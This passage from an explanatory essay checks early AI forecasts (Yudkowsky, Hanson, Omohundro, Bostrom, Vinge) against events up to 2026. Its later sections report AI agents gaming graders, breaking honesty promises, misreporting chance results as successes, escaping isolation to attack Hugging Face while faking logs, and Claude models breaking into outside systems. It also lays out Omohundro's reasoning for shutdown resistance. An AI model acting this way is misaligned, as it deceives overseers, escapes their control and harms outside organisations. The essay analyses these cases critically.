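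The details fit less well. Theorem proving, which Moravec placed in the foothills, was much harder than EQP made it look, and machines reached the highest level at it only after they had begun to acquire two of the skills he placed on the peaks. A language model could pass for a person in a five-minute chat in 2025, the year before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Moravec's explanation can't easily account for that order, since talking to other people is a much older skill than mathematics. The amount of training data explains it better. People have left a vast written record of how they talk, but hardly any record of what their hands feel and do while they work.

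### Robots

Movement has turned out to be easier for robots than handling things. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told Nautilus that robots are now very good at locomotion and acrobatics, and can run a half marathon faster than a person, but are not close to people in dexterity. Most useful physical work depends on dexterity.

Outsiders can't easily tell how fast this is changing. As Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that anybody can try at home, so most people judge by demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room the makers arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Editing can also make the robot look faster and more reliable than it is.

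Moravec compared his four generations of robots to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. Each generation was to build on the one before, as animal brains did. The robot vacuum cleaners of 2010 were simpler than his lizard, which was supposed to handle a range of household jobs. Huxiu reports that he told his interviewer in 2026 that his current vacuum cleaner, the latest of several, was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. It is hard to say whether today's robots have reached the mouse stage. They can learn from examples and practise in simulation, which he did not expect until the monkey stage, but they cope with clutter and surprises far less well than a real mouse does.

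The larger problem is that the most capable AI does not fit anywhere in this sequence. Gwern asks where Moravec would put GPT-3, and there is no good answer, because a language model reasons and converses without having passed through the lizard or mouse stage. Moravec had expected programs that reason and robots that perceive to develop separately and eventually merge. He also thought robots would lead, because a robot cannot leave the hard parts of a task to a human user, and he hoped they would support an industry much larger than the computer industry of the 1990s. Instead, the computer industry paid for most of the progress, and robot builders are now using its neural networks.

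Robots could still reach his human level by 2040. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves going and increase their numbers if every person died, which depends partly on what humanoid robots can do. Cotra thinks that point is close, while Lee thinks it may never come.

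## Did they foresee how fast AI would advance and who would build it?

AI had advanced quickly by the end of 2026, but without the sudden runaway that several of these writers expected. AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, though, and Good and Yudkowsky expected this feedback to start the runaway, so their boldest claims about speed are still unsettled. Few of these writers predicted that large, rich companies would build advanced AI, as they did.

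### Three pictures of speed

Vinge explained the coming speed-up by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt about as slowly as natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world. People can imagine the results instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds to bring another jump of that size. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off, and that the human era could then end within days or months. He expected one warning sign to be even the most radical ideas spreading faster and faster.

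Kurzweil expected progress to follow a single exponential curve, with no sudden break when human-level AI arrived. He predicted that a machine would pass as human in 2029 and that the singularity would follow sixteen years later, in 2045.

The record so far looks more like Kurzweil's picture. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can reliably complete by how long they take a human expert. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four months. Annual growth therefore rose from about threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said her team had not expected "such a straight line".

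Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Separate straight-line trends for ordinary language models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fitted those three best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

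A jump like that is sharper than a perfectly smooth curve allows, but tiny compared with the one Vinge predicted. The acceleration fits Kurzweil's law that the rate of progress itself rises. But he derived that law from the falling cost of hardware, and a new way of training models seems to have caused most of the acceleration here.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts and the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

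Yudkowsky's mechanism is easiest to follow in his remarks from the 2011 debate, which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, quotes at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A small team of programmers adds some deep insights of its own to published research. Working with little computing power, it writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this.
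2. The AI improves its own design, and the improved version is better at finding the next improvement.
3. After "some number of years" the AI reaches a critical point. From there it improves by a factor of between a hundred and a million, until it can develop nanotechnology, and by much more after that.
4. By then nobody else can catch up. The AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and keep rival AIs out of them.

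Haggstrom (2013), a Swedish mathematician, summarised the timescale of the rapid phase as "perhaps weeks or even hours".

Hanson began from the fact that people use tools to make better tools:

1. One kind of tool helps to improve a second, which helps to improve a third, which helps to improve the first. When such loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve very quickly.
2. These bursts usually run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy for good.
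3. A useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and a large community of builders and users has to find them.
4. Firms buy parts from one another, share technical standards and copy what works. One firm's gains therefore spread to its suppliers and rivals, and they grow together.

To test his opponent's idea, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It would spend millions improving a set of tools that improve one another, keep nearly all the results secret, and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work.

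Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. The team had the right tools decades early and used them in their own work, yet they never became radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because so many small insights were still missing.

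Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors level, such as leaks of information. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but left their brains the same, whereas an AI would be improving the thing that does the thinking. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should build on their successes any better than a team of people with good tools.

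Yudkowsky expected a small program to be enough, mostly for biological reasons. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and he said the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they do not outdo us in any branch of science. He took this to mean that a small change in design can make an enormous difference.

Garfinkel answered that a short design can still need vast computing power to turn into a mind. Modern neural networks support his point, since their code is short but training them takes enormous computing power.

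### How the two sides have done

| Question | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the advances? | A small team with a few deep insights | A large community making many small improvements | Several rival companies, drawing on decades of shared research |
| What do they need? | Little computing power | Plenty of resources and accumulated knowledge | Enormous computing power and most of the text on the internet |
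| What do outsiders see beforehand? | Very little | Growth shared among many firms | Years of products, sales and investment |
| How general are the systems? | One design for every kind of thinking | Broad stores of knowledge, built up piece by piece | One training method for language, code and mathematics |
| How does the machine get its mind? | Programmers write it | Engineers scan and copy human brains | Engineers train a neural network |
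| What does self-improvement do? | It gives one project an unbeatable lead | It adds one more loop to the economy | It has roughly doubled the pace at one company |

Hanson did better on who would build AI and what they would need. Customers were paying for AI long before it could redesign itself. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. These figures are very hard to reconcile with a scenario in which nobody notices a basement project until it takes over the world.

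Yudkowsky did better on generality. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand. Garfinkel, who mostly sides with Hanson, calls it a clear dead end. Systems trained by one general method have beaten hand-built ones almost everywhere, an outcome even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's position was, and it came sooner than Yudkowsky had argued. But he had expected the generality to come from a clever design, and much of it came from scale.

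Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about secrecy. Hanson expected information to leak, as it had during the industrial revolution, and several companies have AI of similar strength. Yudkowsky expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart shared with his fellow scientists, and the leading companies have become secretive. When Anthropic let METR examine its research in 2026, the company removed details that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". It would have had no reason to remove them unless its rivals were close enough to use them.

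### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on Yudkowsky's feedback loop. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

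The number is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than its rivals, or only that the larger sample averaged out some noise. Outsiders cannot check the work properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

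The result surprised people who follow the subject professionally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. Vinge had expected the trigger to surprise researchers, and this is a mild version of that, though a doubled pace is far from a runaway.

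A doubling of overall progress implies a larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capabilities also grow because companies train with more computing power, so for AI help to double the overall pace, the search for better methods must speed up by more, perhaps two to three times. That search needs both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

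progress in methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays fixed, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the equation behind it.

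METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company will buy them more of it as they become more productive. His model, taken from Greenblatt, calculates progress as labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental computing to the power 0.45. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if computing stays fixed, but only twice the labour if computing also doubles. Once he allows for the extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

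Tadepalli's argument is also relevant to the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In Yudkowsky's basement scenario, the AI needs nothing from outside to improve itself. If the self-improvement loop at Anthropic depends partly on new chips, it also depends on chip factories, power companies and investors, as Hanson said such loops do.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's models did the rating, and people supervised the work, so "led" may overstate Claude's role. But a rise this large in six months is hard to attribute entirely to lenient rating.

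AI does much worse when it has to make a discovery alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

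Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent once Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then presented the results as successes in their reports. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still fell short of its result, which suggests that the models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

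These findings are compatible. METR measured how fast a company improves when people and AI work together, and the people can supply the judgement the models lack. Epoch AI tested models working alone, but on only one problem, and Owen and Bye expect better scores as models improve. Yudkowsky's runaway, however, requires an AI that can work without human researchers, and the models available in October 2026 could not.

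### What remains untested

Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does all the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research, this adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An intelligence explosion requires the loop to keep accelerating even when the supply of computing power stays fixed.

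METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his mind less about the second. A doubled pace rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would already have stopped any such speed-up, but experiments could still become the limit later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case better software cannot replace more chips. He concluded that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, and that an explosion afterwards is more likely but far from inevitable.

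Yudkowsky's claim about a critical point is also untested. He has said that runaway progress should certainly begin well above John von Neumann's level, but he is less sure about lower levels. He also allowed for some years of slower progress first. The steady improvement up to 2026 is therefore strong evidence against his scenario of a small project building advanced AI in a basement, but very little evidence against an intelligence explosion.

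Yudkowsky's claim about a single winner also needs more evidence, because METR studied only one company. If that company's lead widened until no rival could catch up, Hanson would be wrong on the point he cared about most. But Yudkowsky would be wrong if other companies automated their research within a few months and kept pace, even if they were all improving very quickly.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes that nothing gets in the way. That pace would be slower than Vinge's days or months but far faster than Kurzweil's sixteen years.

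### The wrong builders

The idea of a seed AI is partly a claim about who will build AI. If a few insights and a modest program are enough, money hardly matters and any brilliant group might succeed, possibly without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky's institute acted on this belief. In 2001 it was developing a programming language called Flare that, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language realistically could. By 2005, Yudkowsky was writing that a good enough theory of AI might let a very small team succeed if its members were brilliant. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on Yudkowsky's early AI designs, but admits he only skimmed some of them.

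De Garis, by contrast, wanted governments to set up national brain-building projects and pay large numbers of scientists to work on them. Moravec's Apollo-scale effort was a similar idea, though he later looked to a robot industry instead.

Advanced AI was built by private companies with very large data centres, not in a basement. Epoch AI's test helps show why a basement was unrealistic. Each model used 3,000 processor hours on its failed attempt, enough to keep a single chip busy for about four months, and a company runs many such experiments before it trains a large model.

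The writers who expected small teams or governments to build advanced AI mostly assumed it would be useful only once it was finished. An unfinished product would then have no customers, so only enthusiasts or the state would fund it. But people turned out to want AI that could do part of a job. According to Todd, the revenue from selling it buys more computing power, which produces better AI and more revenue. Hanson's hypothetical company UberTool, which planned to sell only a few minor patents until it was ready to dominate everything, would have lost to a company that sold each version it developed.

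Even so, these companies resemble UberTool in some ways. They use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can, and much of that use goes toward building the next model.

### Was Yudkowsky overconfident?

Garfinkel used the debate as one of several examples in arguing against relying on Yudkowsky's judgement. By 2022, Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should take his reasoning seriously but give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. He called Yudkowsky's record "at best fairly mixed" and thought he tended to state dramatic views with too much confidence.

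Garfinkel's clearest examples were old predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought people would almost certainly misuse it deliberately. In 2001 he thought his own small team might well build a superhuman AI within about a decade. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's extreme claim in his debate with Hanson needed very strong reasons, and that Yudkowsky had given weak ones. He further argued that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 per cent based on arguments that still had large gaps.

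Garfinkel said he had chosen these examples because they were bad. He called them "cherry-picked" and added that a full survey would look better. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. One critic replied that anybody could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in the same movement. This is a good objection to treating the post as a measure of accuracy, because a hand-picked list can prove that someone made serious mistakes but not how often. For that reason, the people who scored Kurzweil tried to mark every prediction in a chapter.

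Critics also objected to the use of the earliest texts. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote them and has publicly disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. The 2001 estimate was presented as "only a guess" that depended on funding. Another reader answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from the record. Garfinkel defended including the nanotechnology case, partly because Yudkowsky's view of nanotechnology, like his later view of AI, was that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

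Garfinkel found no sign that Yudkowsky had learned from the mistake, but the critic pointed to a 2021 passage in which Yudkowsky discussed his 1999 dates. Yudkowsky wrote that he had been plainly wrong and that hardly anyone at the time attached probabilities to forecasts. He also rejected the idea that his youthful error showed nobody else could do better. He therefore admitted the error, but gave little reason to trust his present confidence more.

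Yudkowsky has not, however, given up his main conclusion from the debate with Hanson. The critic agreed with him that progress would be sudden, and added that it is unfair to blame someone for not admitting an error he does not believe he made. The critic also argued that the case for danger never depended on a takeoff lasting a week, and would be about as strong if the takeoff lasted several years. That version of the claim is much easier to defend in 2026, but it gives up the rapid takeoff that made Yudkowsky's position distinctive in 2008.

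Another commenter thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. The commenter argued that people who open up a new subject will get a lot wrong, and that most people with spotless records have made no large claims, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". On this view, readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his ideas unusual weight. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said that being original and judging probabilities well are separate skills.

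The probabilities can matter a great deal in practice. A third participant considered the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. That work would keep one ten-thousandth of its value if AI had a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, but more than half if the chance were below 50 per cent.

Events since 2022 have strengthened Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would need little computing power. But Garfinkel also thought the prediction of a sudden jump was very likely to fail, and METR's assessment makes that view harder to defend.

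## Which failures of AI systems did they foresee?

These writers' warnings about how AI would go wrong have held up better than the dates they predicted. By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations, tried to fool the software that graded them, and broken promises when they expected that to improve their scores. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described similar failures before 2010. They were less accurate about the causes, and they mostly missed the faults that ordinary users run into every day.

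### Why a chess robot would resist shutdown

Omohundro's prediction was the most general. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. He said it made no difference what the goal was, or whether engineers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it were powerful enough and its designers were careless, he argued, it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His reasoning runs as follows:

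1. Better software would improve the robot's chess for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. If programmers block access to its code, it treats the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to do the forbidden work.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, and every later version would then pursue the wrong thing. It therefore needs an exact statement of what it wants. Omohundro expected this to be a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome by how desirable it is.
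3. It guards that formula. If someone gave a book-loving machine the goal of burning books, it would destroy the things it now values.
4. It protects itself, because it can't play chess while it is off.
5. It gathers space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. Nothing in the goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

The second step rests on a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. The theorem shows that an agent can avoid every weakness of this kind only by acting as if it were maximising some utility function. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, but Omohundro expected that a machine able to inspect itself would look for all of them.

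He allowed some exceptions to the third step. For instance, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponent as a deterrent.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the fourth step. He complained that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, while audience members had stood up and shouted at him.

The fourth step amounts to a comparison of costs. The robot gains by resisting shutdown if

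chance that resisting works × games saved > games lost by trying.

Suppose a chess machine expects to play 1,000 more games if it is not switched off, and that resisting shutdown forfeits one game and has a 1 per cent chance of working. The expected gain from resisting is 10 games, which is more than the one it forfeits, so it resists. If its goal covers only the game in progress, the expected gain is at most 0.01 of a game, and it does nothing. The prediction therefore holds only for a machine whose goal extends well into the future and that considers actions outside the game. Deep Blue searched only chess positions, so it would not have considered its power cable however fast it ran.

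### What Omohundro assumed

Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weak claim is that an ordinary AI design could end up with these drives. They called this "nearly certainly true" because each step leaves the system better at pursuing its original goal. The strong claim is that such a design very probably would end up with the drives, and they found four hidden assumptions in it.

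They found the first by looking at people. If an AI can have any motive a person can have, people should show the drives too, but many don't. Plenty of people make no effort to become more rational, and some turn down powerful careers. Omohundro cited the $8 billion that people spend on self-improvement as evidence for his view, so the people who spend nothing on it should count as evidence against it. His argument has to assume either that advanced AIs will have different motives than these people do, or that these people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

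The second assumption is that the benefits of becoming a strict maximiser outweigh the drawbacks. A maximiser sacrifices anything its formula leaves out, so a system that is unsure of its own values might consider it too dangerous to write them down as a formula. The benefit may also be small. People are far from perfectly rational and fall for extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Agents in a group might also agree to be less rational individually so that they can get along.

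Any series of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough, so calling a system a maximiser predicts nothing by itself. Omohundro's argument therefore needs the other two assumptions. The first is that realistic AI systems are alike enough for general claims about them to hold, which is more plausible if their goals are simple. The second is that the drives are strong enough to override everything else. A system with a drive to acquire more computing power may still be harmless if it also has a goal of obeying the law.

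Armstrong and colleagues still thought the argument was valuable as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. An engineer can ask where a real design departs from the model and whether that makes the design safer. This is a sensible way to apply the argument to the systems of 2026, since a neural network's goal isn't written in its code.

### Paperclips

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first used paperclips to argue that a machine need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, the paper describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The paper contains no order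 from a factory owner that the machine takes too literally, though people often retell the story that way.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would guard its goal for the same reason Omohundro gave five years later, but he also found the idea reassuring. He argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly should stay friendly, just as a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you. He restricted this argument to machines with a single, explicit top goal, which he recommended building. Engineers instead built systems whose tendencies are spread across billions of learned numbers, so neither the warning nor the reassurance applies directly to them.

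Minsky gave a similar example, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the Earth into computers. Here too the goal is harmless, and the danger comes from a very powerful machine that sets no limit on its efforts.

### Smiles and tanks

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making AI benevolent by training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and posture. Engineers would then build this recognition into more capable machines as a reward, so that those machines would act to make people happy. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

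In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He said Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for giving a machine motives, with one particular kind of neural network. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build one that recognises faces better than people do, and that such a machine would not mistake a molecule for a smile.

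In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky told a story about researchers who train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorts their test photographs perfectly but fails for the army, because every tank photograph was taken on a cloudy day and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source for the story and that it might not be true.

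His main argument does not depend on the story. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" divides these into examples and non-examples, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts. A trainer relying on labels alone would have to label every possible picture to identify the right concept. In practice the learning method has to be biased toward some concepts, and that bias may not match what the trainer had in mind. If the training photographs include no molecular smiley faces, a concept of "smile" that includes them fits the photographs as well as one that does not.

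Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard had succeeded and that the machine could identify exactly what people call a smile. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem well behaved. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would go wrong even though it identified smiles perfectly, because smiles were only a stand-in for what its makers wanted.

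Hibbard was right about recognition. AI systems can easily tell a smiling person from a drawing of one after seeing only a tiny share of the possible pictures. Their learning methods evidently favour concepts much closer to ours than one would expect from Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts. Yudkowsky's argument about stand-ins has held up much better.

### Would competition favour the dangerous machines?

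Vinge objected to Drexler's hope that built-in rules or physical confinement would keep superhuman machines safe. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that competition between people would favour the dangerous versions. He argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he thought, the captives could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

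The market has not worked quite as Vinge expected. Leading companies sell AI systems with built-in restrictions, and customers buy them. A bank loses nothing if its chatbot refuses to help with hacking, and it avoids some lawsuits. But Vinge was writing about rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe. Nobody has written such rules, so nobody knows how much they would reduce the machine's abilities.

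### Systems that aim at the grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader is whatever rates a system's answers. Researchers call a system reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what people want, a reward-seeking system behaves identically to one that is trying to do what they want.

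Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that was impossible to complete without breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

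| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. Some models did recognise such tests, and one wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

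The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, by amounts that varied between tests. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results do not show how the released o3 behaves, since safety training might change the pattern. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly scores as well as an honest system, so training has nothing to correct.

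In his 2008 talk, Omohundro came close to predicting this. He discussed "wireheading", named after rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and pressed a button for stimulation instead of eating. A chess robot whose goal was to maximise an internal count of its wins could simply raise the count. He thought designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. Developers who train a system by reward can't do that directly, because the training program can only reward what a grader detects.

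The cause matches Yudkowsky's second argument better. During training, the grader rewarded what the developers wanted, so training could not teach the system which of the two to follow. One late version of o3 was asked for an odd number and given data showing that a grader rewarded even ones. It understood the request but disregarded it to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but it shows that a system can know what a person wants and still do something else.

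Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a system that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that is protecting some other goal from being trained away. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted the second behavior, known as goal-guarding, but these results are not evidence for or against it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on their ability to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

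The incident began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. Some agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, found one another, and within hours worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool this check, although the investigators understand that OpenAI was not running it. Agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

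Part of this closely matches the mechanism Omohundro described. The agents' goal was a passing score, which is narrow and fairly harmless, but they reasoned from it that they should seek things that help with almost any goal, such as credentials and shared infrastructure. They treated their isolation as an obstacle. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and stayed out.

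Self-protection fits much less well. The agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer. Some agents that took such risks believed they had little to lose, because they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an illegitimate answer. But they also spoke of helping the group. This looks more like Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that agents might give up some individual advantage for a group.

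The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the same investigation, notes that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked output, all of it small tests that were easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Their motive was therefore mostly different from the one in many older warnings, in which machines hide from their makers, though the faked records alone might suggest otherwise.

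The investigators did not report agents rewriting their own code or protecting their goals from change, but a short inquiry into a single attack could easily miss such behavior. They spent six days at OpenAI and covered only one week and a fixed list of questions. They also had to rely heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

The incident gives Vinge some support. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had released, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Companies want persistence because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't finish a day's work, but the same trait may make an agent harder to contain. But OpenAI said afterwards that it had deactivated the unreleased model and barred its own researchers from using it, so competition did not keep the more dangerous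 model in use in this case. Vinge also expected confined AIs to escape by outwitting people who thought much more slowly, whereas these agents began by exploiting a gap in a shared system that nobody had designed to keep its users apart.

### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

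In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

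Human error caused most of this incident. The test asked Claude to break into computers, and the testers had wrongly assured it that the computers were simulated. Omohundro said a chess robot would also try to break into other machines, but it would do so to gain resources for its chess. Claude resembled his single-minded agent only in its recklessness, since that agent gives no weight to anything outside its goal.

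The tank story is a closer match, because behaviour that suited the test caused harm in a setting that differed in one important way. But the network in the story could not detect the difference, whereas Claude had evidence of it and discounted that evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

### What they missed

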